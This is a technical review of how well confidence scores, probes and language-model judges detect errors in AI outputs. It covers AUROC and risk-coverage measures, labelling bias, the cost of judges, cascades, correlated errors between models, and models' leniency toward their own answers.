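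Confident errors dominate the area. The sentence at 0.90 is among the accepted ones in seven of the ten rows and contributes 72% of the total, compared with less than 7% for the sentence at 0.40. Luo and colleagues consider this sensible, because confident errors survive at almost any threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls the weight excessive and proposes dividing the accepted errors by all outputs instead of by the accepted ones. The area under that curve depends only on the error AUROC and the accuracy:

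generalised area = (1 − error AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

In the example it is 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095. The choice between the two areas matters less to an office that already knows its budget. An office that will accept 70% of sentences needs the risk at that coverage, which is one in seven, and can ignore the risk at 40% coverage.

### Comparing systems with different generators

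Error AUROC can rise when a system gets worse. Suppose the assistant also gets the sentence scored 0.50 wrong and nothing else changes. There are now four wrong sentences and six right ones. The wrong sentence scores lower in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.875. The ranking improves because the extra error was easy to spot, but visitors now get one more wrong sentence.

Ding and colleagues did this on a larger scale with a classifier tested on 10,000 images. They counted the least confident correct predictions as wrong and left everything else unchanged. Changing 300 predictions reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 92.3% but raised the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.981, even though the altered classifier did no better than the original at any threshold. The area under the risk-coverage curve rose by more than a third, correctly reflecting the decline.

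*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes excess area as a measure that can be applied across models, because it removes the effect of a model's own accuracy. Ding and colleagues object that removing this effect makes excess area as misleading as AUROC for choosing a system. The ten sentences support their objection, since the extra error raises the full area from 0.153 to 0.174 but lowers the excess area from 0.088 to 0.062. Excess area is a reasonable measure of how much a better checker could still improve a given system. An office choosing between two assistants, each with its own checker, should compare the full areas or, better, the selective risks at the escalation rate it can afford.

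### When the score and the labels share a bias

All these measures depend on correct labels, and researchers often get labels from a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. One common program, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words the two share. Suppose the reference answer is "1932" and the assistant writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". All of the reference appears in the answer, but only one of the answer's seven words appears in the reference. The usual score combining these two fractions, F1, is 0.25. Several studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so they would label this correct answer an error.

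Whole-sequence probability and ROUGE-L scores both fall as answers get longer. A test of that probability against ROUGE-L labels would therefore find low confidence on many answers labeled wrong, even if the probability were unrelated to factual accuracy.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how much the labelling method matters. They applied eight scoring methods to four models on four question sets and varied only the labelling method, using seven in all. The ranking of the scoring methods changed with the labels. Baselines that used only the length of the answer were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models did the labelling.

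To see which labels to trust, the researchers collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed with people best, and their verdicts depended little on answer length. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend them, but warn that a judge's mistakes may match a score's mistakes in ways subtler than a shared dependence on length. The risk is greatest when the same model supplies both the score and the labels, since a false answer that the model treats as true would then receive both high confidence and a "correct" label.

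### When an automatic labeller makes mistakes

Labelling errors do limited harm if they have nothing to do with the score. Let a be the share of outputs labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If both shares are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.76 shows up as about 0.71. Every score's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a large enough sample will still rank the scores correctly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a matching result for a balanced sample, where mislabelling 5% of outputs at random shifts an AUROC of 0.76 by an average of about 0.026, though the worst case is much larger.

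In the ten-sentence example, a labeller that is right about nine sentences can still raise or lower the AUROC, depending on which sentence it gets wrong. If it marks the correct sentence scored 0.50 as an error, the AUROC rises to 0.875. If it marks the correct sentence scored 0.95 as an error instead, the AUROC falls to 0.58.

Real labelling errors are rarely random. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 300 answers from a small Llama model. When the prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 called 110 factually correct answers wrong and missed only one real error. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it made 20 false alarms and missed 13 errors. Added detail was a large part of the problem. In a separate test, removing it from the answers cut the false-alarm rate from 53% to 23%. Answers with added detail are also longer, so these mistakes are likely to make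 any score that drops with length look better at detecting errors than it is.

Ilia and Aziz measured how automatic labels distort AUROC, using human labels for four small models' answers to factual questions as the reference. They ranked seven scores by AUROC under the human labels and then under a range of automatic ones. The scores that ranked highest under human labels tended to lose the most AUROC. On one model's trivia answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and lost an average of 0.11 even with the automatic labellers that agreed well with people. On another model's trivia answers, the worst of the seven scores gained 0.29 under poor labellers and usually ranked first or second. Shrinkage towards 0.5 would explain some of the best scores' losses, because it lowers a high AUROC more than one near 0.5. For a bad score to overtake good ones, the labelling errors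 must depend on the score.

How often a labeller agreed with people only roughly predicted whether it gave the right ranking. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing an automatic labeller by computing the AUROC twice on a small sample, once with its labels and once with human ones. Of the 67 papers they surveyed, 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of those did even the simpler test of comparing the labels with human judgements. Ilia and Aziz's own samples had 100 answers for each combination of model and question set, mostly labelled by one person, so the exact losses are uncertain.

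### Too few errors, or too few right answers

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the number of examples in the rarer class. In the example, three errors can be placed in a ranking of ten in 120 ways, and 16 of these give an AUROC of 0.76 or more, so a score with no information would do at least this well 13% of the time. The error rate among the accepted sentences is also uncertain. One error in seven gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 51% (Wilson's method). With 100 errors in 700 accepted sentences, the interval would be 12% to 17%.

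Researchers commonly use a bootstrap interval for AUROC. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled outputs, with replacement, and recompute the AUROC. They repeat this about 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the values. If several sentences come from one answer, drawing whole answers is better, because errors in the same answer often occur together.

A test with 200 questions can still be too small to judge a score if the model answers few of them correctly. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four scores on two models small enough to run on a laptop, using 200 trivia questions for each. One model answered 12 correctly and the other only 5, so each correct answer from the second model determined a fifth of the AUROC. The bootstrap intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. For semantic entropy on the first model, the interval ran from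 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.86, which is very good.

Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking of the scores reversed from one model to the other is stronger than their intervals support. On the second model, all four scores were between 0.856 and 0.892, and a single right answer could easily have changed their order. The results show that a ranking from one model is weak evidence about the ranking on another, at least with samples this small.

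The same study also gives an example of suspicious labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, all four scores had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal attribute this to the automatic labeller, which put the models' accuracy at around 60%, when published figures for models of this size are below 30%. The labeller probably was faulty, and comparing apparent accuracy with published figures is an easy check. But the study had no human labels for these answers. Models may also repeat misconceptions confidently and consistently, which would lower the AUROC even with perfect labels.

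When the generator is good, a random sample contains few errors. If one sentence in ten is wrong, the sample needs about 1,000 labels to include 100 errors, and if one in a hundred is wrong, it needs about 10,000. Labelling a larger share of the low-confidence bands, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, will usually find the same number of errors with fewer labels. The high-confidence bands still need a substantial random sample, because each error found there represents many unlabelled ones.

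### When a judge's labels save money

Human labels are often the largest cost of the test. A language-model judge can label thousands of outputs cheaply, but people still have to label some of them to measure the judge's mistakes. Choi and colleagues calculate when using a judge this way saves money in estimating a generator's overall accuracy.

Let s be the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and α the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. It then accepts a share q = sθ + α(1 − θ) of all outputs, and rearranging gives the corrected accuracy:

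θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the assistant's right sentences and 25% of its wrong ones. If it accepts 74% of all the sentences, the corrected accuracy is (0.74 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.70.

People have to estimate s and α from a limited number of labels, and any error in those estimates carries over into θ. Dividing by s − α magnifies it. If a human label costs c_H and a judge's verdict costs c_L, the judge is cheaper for the same precision when:

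(√A + √(D × c_L / c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)²

D = q(1 − q) / (s − α)²

A reflects the uncertainty from measuring the judge's error rates, D reflects the uncertainty from using a limited number of verdicts, and θ(1 − θ) reflects the uncertainty from having people label a random sample. For the judge above, A is 0.163, D is 0.393 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.21. If verdicts were free, the office would need 22% fewer human labels. If it has to pay for them, the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than about 131 times as much as a verdict, or $1.31 at one cent per verdict.

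A slightly worse judge may never be worth using. If it accepts 40% of the wrong sentences instead of 25%, the share of its verdicts that are right falls only from 89% to 84.5%. But A rises to 0.297, above 0.21, so the office would need more human labels than in a direct audit, even if the verdicts were free.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, and only six of the 56 pairings could save any human labels. For the judge to save money, a human label had to cost at least about $0.09 in the best of the six and $21.55 in the worst. On a second set of questions, with images, no pairing could save labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but the method would have needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge could be right about as often by accepting nearly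 every answer.

The calculation favours the judge in two ways. It leaves out the cost of finding enough right and wrong outputs to measure s and α. It also compares the judge with a simple random audit, although sorting the outputs into confidence bands can make a direct audit cheaper. The questions were also all multiple choice, with known answers.

The two rates, s and α, can correct an overall accuracy estimate, but they can't correct a confidence score's AUROC if the judge makes more mistakes at some confidence levels than at others. The office would then have to measure both rates separately in each confidence band, which takes more human labels and reduces the saving.

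## How well do the scores track errors in today's language models?

In studies published in 2026, most confidence scores had an error AUROC between about 0.55 and 0.8. That is better than chance, but a system that relies on these scores still accepts many errors. Some trained probes did better on material similar to their training data. The results vary a lot with the task, and most come from fairly small open models, whose token probabilities and hidden states anyone can read.

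### Sixteen methods on seventeen datasets

For *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues ran their 16 scoring methods on answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 17 datasets cover tasks from trivia to code. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, labelled each answer correct or wrong by comparing it with reference answers. The researchers left out refusals, trained the methods that require it on 60% of each dataset, and tested every method on a separate 20%.

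The table averages error AUROCs over the four models. Each of the first three columns also averages over all methods with that kind of access. The last column covers a single probe, SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023.

| Task | Text only | Token probabilities | Hidden states | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Writing from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
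| Summarising news | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science and theorem problems | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Writing code | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Calling software tools | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

On average, access to the model's internals makes less difference than the task does, but probes vary widely. Across all datasets and models, SAPLMA and another probe, MIND, both had an AUROC of 0.75, while three of the other white-box methods had about 0.6. Perplexity, which needs no training, reached 0.68. An operator who can read hidden states still has to find a probe that works on the task.

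Stated confidence was especially unstable. On the trivia questions it had an AUROC of 0.83 with Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.58 with Qwen3 8B. With the same Llama model it fell to 0.54 on tool calls and 0.51 on multilingual reading, which is barely better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's stated confidence was nearly as useful as its token probabilities, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model. Stated confidence may be more useful in larger models. On the seven datasets where Li and colleagues also tested a 70B Llama model, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.61 for the 3B Llama, 0.68 for the 8B and 0.71 for the 70B. The AUROC hardly differed between the two Qwen models.

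Sampling extra answers took much longer than computing perplexity and detected errors only slightly better. With Llama 3.2 3B, scoring 100 examples by perplexity took 4.5 seconds, compared with about 435 seconds for most methods that draw five extra answers to each question. Over the four datasets used for this timing, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.67 in the full test. Measuring how much wording the sampled answers share gave 0.70, and SAPLMA gave 0.72 while taking about as long to run as perplexity. SAPLMA needs labelled examples, which the timing leaves out.

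The low numbers may partly reflect bad labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled even the code, although running tests would have been more reliable. It also judged news summaries against a reference summary, although a good summary can take many forms. Random labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. However, the researchers chose each score's direction using the test data, which inflates some results, since an AUROC of 0.45 would appear as 0.55. Some test sets were also tiny. One of the two code sets had 33 examples, and the 95% interval for perplexity on it ran from 0.30 to 0.77.

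### How much error a good probe removes

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores with human judgements. Their probe has about 25 million parameters and reads the hidden states of a much larger model. It marks each claim in an answer and gives it an uncertainty score. If a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901, the probe should flag only the year, since she won it in 1903.

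To make training labels, the researchers drew 20 more answers to each question and asked a language model whether each of them supported or contradicted each claim. The label is the share of contradictions among the answers that mention the claim:

label = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If nine answers support a claim, three contradict it and eight don't mention it, its label is 3/12, or 0.25. The probe learns to predict this number in a single pass, without drawing the 20 answers. Its AUROC was 0.939 for Qwen3-14B and between 0.908 and 0.944 for four other open models. These figures are much higher than those in *OpenHalDet*, but the task is easier. No outside source of facts went into the labels, so the AUROC measures how well the probe predicts when the model will contradict itself.

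The human judgements are a better test. Five annotators checked 2,000 of Qwen3-14B's claims and found 18.6% of them wrong. Dropping the 20% of claims that the probe scored as most uncertain cut the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report the rates after dropping 40% and 60%, and from these one can work out where the errors were. Per 1,000 claims:

| Claims, from most to least uncertain | Errors | Error rate |
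|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 102 | 51% |
| Next 200 | 37 | 18% |
| Next 200 | 22 | 11% |
| Last 400 | 25 | 6% |

Escalating the first 200 claims would catch 55% of the errors, compared with 20% for 200 chosen at random. Escalating the next 200 would catch about as many errors as checking another 200 at random. One error in seven is among the 400 claims the probe was most sure of.

Scores that take less effort to obtain did worse on the same claims. Dropping the 20% of claims with the highest token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability at each token, left an error rate of 15.2%. Using stated confidence instead left 16.4%. Stated confidence was at a slight disadvantage because it gave a whole answer one score, so it couldn't separate the wrong year from the correct nationality. These results come from one model and one training run, on questions of the same kinds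 as those in the probe's training data.

### Wrong answers with no disagreement

A probe that learns from disagreement can't learn to flag a falsehood that appears in every sample. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested how much this matters, using short answers to trivia and medical questions from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, trained on the model's hidden states for the question to predict whether its answer will match the reference. On the trivia questions the error AUROCs were:

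| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Neither entropy nor the probe is better in general, and their scores often differ on which answers are risky, with a rank correlation between 0.34 and 0.54. With Qwen, a large share of the answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero. The probe gave many of these wrong answers a higher risk than the right ones.

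Ties at zero limit how far an operator can lower the error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of zero and 60 of those are wrong. Even the strictest usable threshold accepts all 400, for an error rate of 15%. An operator who wants an error rate of at most 10% can't reach it with this score, however few answers they are willing to accept.

Phillips and colleagues saw this problem when they set thresholds to meet error targets on one set of questions and measured the error rates on another. For Ministral on biomedical questions, thresholds based on entropy alone produced error rates far above targets of 15% or less. Combining entropy with the probe's score brought the error rates much closer to the targets. The combination usually helped elsewhere too, though on the hardest medical questions adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably improve how well the system met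 its targets. The models got many of those questions wrong, which Phillips and colleagues think made the probe harder to calibrate.

The 0.88 for Llama also depends on how the test was set up. Li and colleagues measured semantic entropy with the same model and trivia collection and got 0.79. The two groups labelled the answers differently, and their prompts and sampling probably differed too. The gap of 0.09 is larger than many of the improvements that researchers report for new methods, so comparing AUROCs from different papers is a poor way to judge which score is better.

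### Long outputs and reasoning

Disputes about labels disappear if every task has exactly one correct output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark of such tasks. A program generates the tasks, which include multiplying matrices, writing code and finding several facts in a long text. Because the program also has the correct answer to each one, it can label every part of a long output without a judge. The study covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

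Outputs were scored at two levels of detail, which in matrix multiplication were single numbers and whole rows. Confidence often failed to separate right numbers from wrong ones, even where it could still separate good rows from bad. It may therefore help choose which rows to check more closely, even when it can't pick out individual wrong numbers.

Pooling the parts of many outputs can hide this failure. Suppose a model fills in 20 matrices of the same size. It gets every number right in ten easy ones, with high confidence, and half the numbers wrong in ten hard ones, with low confidence throughout. If confidence within a hard matrix is unrelated to which numbers are wrong, the AUROC within each hard matrix is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is still 0.83, because two-thirds of the right numbers come from the easy matrices and score above every wrong number. An operator can use the pooled AUROC to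 decide which matrices to check, but needs the AUROC within individual outputs to decide which numbers to check.

The researchers also changed parts of outputs partway through and let the models continue. Errors in the earlier text made later errors more likely, and the correctness of the output as a whole mattered more than the correctness of the part just before. If a check finds a mistake early in a long output, it makes sense to distrust everything after it, even if the later text has high confidence scores.

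Reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to the remaining errors. This held both for models prompted to work step by step and for models trained to reason before answering. An operator can often fix poor calibration by fitting a correction to labelled outputs, but a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't fix poor ranking.

That doesn't necessarily make reasoning models worse to use with a checker. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and 20 of those get the lowest scores while the other 10 are scattered among the right answers. The error AUROC is then 0.83. If reasoning corrects 15 of the 20 lowest-scoring errors and 2 of the scattered ones, the AUROC drops to 0.69, because most of the errors that were easy to detect are gone. But an operator who escalates the 20 lowest-scoring answers now accepts about 7 errors instead of 10. Some of the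 decline in the study may be harmless in this way.

The study computed confidence from the final answer only, not from the reasoning before it. A model that has already reached a result in its reasoning may then write that result with high probability, whether or not it is right. Any uncertainty would appear only in the reasoning, which the score does not cover.

### Judges with the same accuracy and different mistakes

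Separate judges also work with closed generators. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a generative model from OpenAI. The judges looked for one type of error at a time in 9,852 items from six datasets. The datasets' labels came mostly from human annotators. Some of the errors were artificial, such as a contradiction inserted into a news story.

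The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it passes. Guessing scores 50%.

| Type of error | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invents or overstates facts | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Lacks support in the source | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% |
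| Breaks the user's instructions | 71.1% | 78.9% |

Perplexity Decider, from the search company Perplexity, was the best decision model except on invented facts, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did best. Judging the whole collection cost $0.21 with Perplexity Decider and $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol.

On support in the source, the type closest to the tourist office's problem, these two judges have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. The collection has 943 responses with an unsupported claim and 1,732 without one. Approximate counts follow from the rates that Liu and colleagues report:

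| | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported responses missed | 297 (31.5%) | 56 (5.9%) |
| Supported responses flagged | 55 (3.2%) | 499 (28.8%) |
| Total responses flagged | 701 | 1,386 |

An office that used Perplexity Decider would have about 700 responses to read, nearly all of them bad. With GPT-6 Sol, staff would read twice as many, and more than a third would be fine, but the office would send out a fifth as many unsupported responses. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a wasted check. The counts also depend on the threshold. Each judge flagged the responses it scored as more likely than not to contain an error. A lower threshold would make Perplexity Decider flag more of the bad responses, along with more of the good ones.

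### How far to trust a confident verdict

Confidence in this study means the judge's confidence in its verdict, and it was only a moderate guide to whether the verdict was mistaken. Averaged over the five types of error, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a mistaken one was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the judge. It was lowest, at 0.64, when the decision models looked for broken instructions, and highest, at 0.75, for invented facts.

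The judges were also overconfident. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points for four of the decision models, by 16 for GPT-6 Sol and by 18 for GPT-6 Luna. Among the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in this gap, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A judge that is well calibrated on one task may therefore be badly calibrated on another. When GPT-6 Luna checked for unsupported claims, at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95 fewer than half of its verdicts were correct.

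Many mistakes came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its mistakes at that level and GPT-6 Luna 47%, while for Clef, a decision model from Cloudflare, the share was only 10%. Clef seems far safer until one looks at how often each judge is that confident. Clef gave 0.9 or more to just 25% of its verdicts, and GPT-6 Sol to 88%. Suppose an operator escalates every verdict below 0.9:

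| Judge | Verdicts escalated | Mistaken verdicts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Clef | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 12% | 31% |

All three judges beat random escalation by 15 to 19 percentage points, so Clef's record at high confidence comes mostly from reporting high confidence less often. The comparison with GPT-6 Sol is rough because GPT-6 Sol wrote its own probability estimates, while the decision models returned probabilities directly.

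### Asking a second cheap judge

Even moderate confidence can be useful for deciding when to consult another model. Liu and colleagues built a cascade of three decision models for each type of error. The most accurate model decides every item except those where its confidence is lowest. It passes these to the second model, which can pass its own low-confidence items to the third. This reverses the usual order, in which a cheap model comes first and a better one handles the difficult cases.

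They also ran a random-escalation control. They plot its results without stating the numbers, but the expected values follow from the accuracy of each judge, because random items are no harder than average. In balanced accuracy:

| Type of error | Best judge alone | Random items passed on (expected) | Least confident items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 78.5% | 82.2% |
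| Invents or overstates facts | 82.7% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Lacks support in the source | 82.7% | 82.6% | 84.6% |

The judges that receive these items are less accurate overall, so sending them random items slightly lowers the result. Sending them the doubtful items raises it to two to four points above that random control. The best settings sent on 20% to 30% of the items, and the cascade cost 1.2% to 3.3% as much as GPT-6 Sol.

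Liu and colleagues chose those settings on the same items they used to measure accuracy. When they chose them on separate items, accuracy fell by at most about half a point and the gain over the best single judge remained, but the cascade's lead over GPT-6 Sol was then too small to distinguish from chance. The best setting for self-contradictions passed no items on to a second judge, and the cascade showed no clear gain on broken instructions. Confidence was a poorer guide to mistakes on these two types, and the judges tended to be wrong about the same self-contradictions, so a second judge could correct few of those mistakes.

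Part of the gain may come simply from flagging more responses. Perplexity Decider rarely flags a good response but misses many bad ones. Jev, which comes second in the cascade for unsupported claims, flags more readily, so passing doubtful items to it has much the same effect as lowering Perplexity Decider's threshold, which the study kept at one half. A fairer test would compare the cascade with a single judge whose threshold had been adjusted on labelled data. That adjustment adds no cost per item.

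### How far the results reach newer models

Although these studies differ in almost every respect, ordinary scores typically have an error AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75 in several of them. Suppose that a fifth of outputs are wrong and that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. Escalating the lowest-scoring fifth then catches about 39% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.7 and 51% at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught 55%, which is therefore a strong result, and the probe required hidden states and a large set of training labels from the same model.

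Errors from better generators may be harder to detect. Perplexity Decider found 96% of the responses with three or more unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one. If newer models make fewer and subtler mistakes, a larger share of their bad responses will be the kind it misses. The responses came from several older models. Perplexity Decider's balanced accuracy was 85% on those from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B but 54%, close to guessing, on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol's stayed between 78% and 81% on all of them. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it is a good reason not to validate a cheap judge on one generator and then use it on a stronger one.

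None of the five studies scored answers written by GPT-6 Astra. SALT tested some fairly recent generators, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax M2.5, but only on artificial tasks, and GPT-6 Sol served only as a judge. Most of the better-performing scores would also be unavailable for GPT-6 Astra, because its API rejected do Rosario and Atef's request for token probabilities and outside users can't read its hidden states. An operator could still use stated confidence, repeated sampling or separate judges, but would have to test them on a labelled sample of the model's own outputs.

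## Why do some errors pass with high confidence?

The worst errors for a system that escalates by confidence are those with high scores. The system accepts them at almost any threshold, and nobody finds them without labelling a sample of accepted outputs. An error can score high because the checker makes the same mistake as the generator, or because neither model has the information to settle the question. An earlier filter may also have removed the errors that the score can detect, leaving those it can't, or the outputs may differ from the ones the developer used to fit the score.

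### Models that make the same mistakes

Suppose a second language model checks the Sydney assistant's sentences without seeing the leaflet. If the assistant gives the wrong year for the bridge and the checker learned the same wrong year in training, the checker may well pass the error.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts any model that can't answer.

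In a regression on the 71 models, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An operator who upgrades both the generator and the checker should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to both models.

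Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, much as a judge without a reference would have to do. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen the same one. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

### Checking one's own answers

The extreme case is a model that checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images from five datasets. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge all of them, which gave 122,364 verdicts in which any acceptance was a mistake. The models judged the answers in fresh sessions, using the same prompt, which didn't reveal which model had written the answer.

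The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when it had written the answer itself. For a model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others, the lower ratio would mean accepting 78% of its own, and the higher ratio 93%. The researchers estimated these ratios with a regression that adjusted for differences between datasets and questions. It also adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily other models accepted each generator's errors, since a model might accept many of its own errors because it accepts almost anything or because its errors are unusually plausible.

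The models also favoured their own correct answers. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their preference for their own answers was on average 7 points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% interval 2 to 12 points). But the difference ranged from −7 to +26 points across the six models, and no single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that models are lenient towards their own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are especially lenient towards their own errors.

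On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. That figure shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because in a smaller comparison the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in text. They had models check solutions to problems ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science, and compared three cases: checking one's own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. Their main measure is the verifier gain:

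verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 25% of the wrong ones, 90% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 20 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across pairs of different models, checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's.

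An extra self-check may add little for newer models because they already check their own work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any error left in such a solution is one the same model has already missed once.

### Stronger generators and harder problems

A checker can also miss an error because the solution containing it is convincing. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba,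 which may explain part of the difference, but nearly all the checkers had more trouble detecting errors from stronger generators.

The researchers' case studies suggest that errors pass more easily when the output doesn't contradict itself. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which the checker could detect. Strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

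On harder problems, checkers accepted fewer of the right solutions but didn't become consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues think that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a checker may reject a right solution because its own is wrong. Difficulty alone therefore seems to cause false alarms more reliably than missed errors, since an error passes only if the checker also finds the wrong answer plausible.

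Some answers can be checked without solving the problem again. Anyone can test a completed Sudoku against the rules, but checking a remembered fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results more on logic and mathematics than on factual questions.

### When the model can't tell valid from invalid

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from errors must generate errors. Their result concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

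Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. The proof imagines a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of it assumed to be valid, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The base model acts as the classifier, and it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of its generated statements that are wrong satisfies:

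err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution those statements make up.

Because each half of the test has equal weight, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of valid statements the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the model's chance of generating one of them.
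- The share of valid statements rejected is at most δ more than the model's chance of generating any statement below the threshold. That chance covers the remaining errors and some valid statements. There are at most |V| of these valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they add no more than |V|/|E|.

Adding the two parts gives err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

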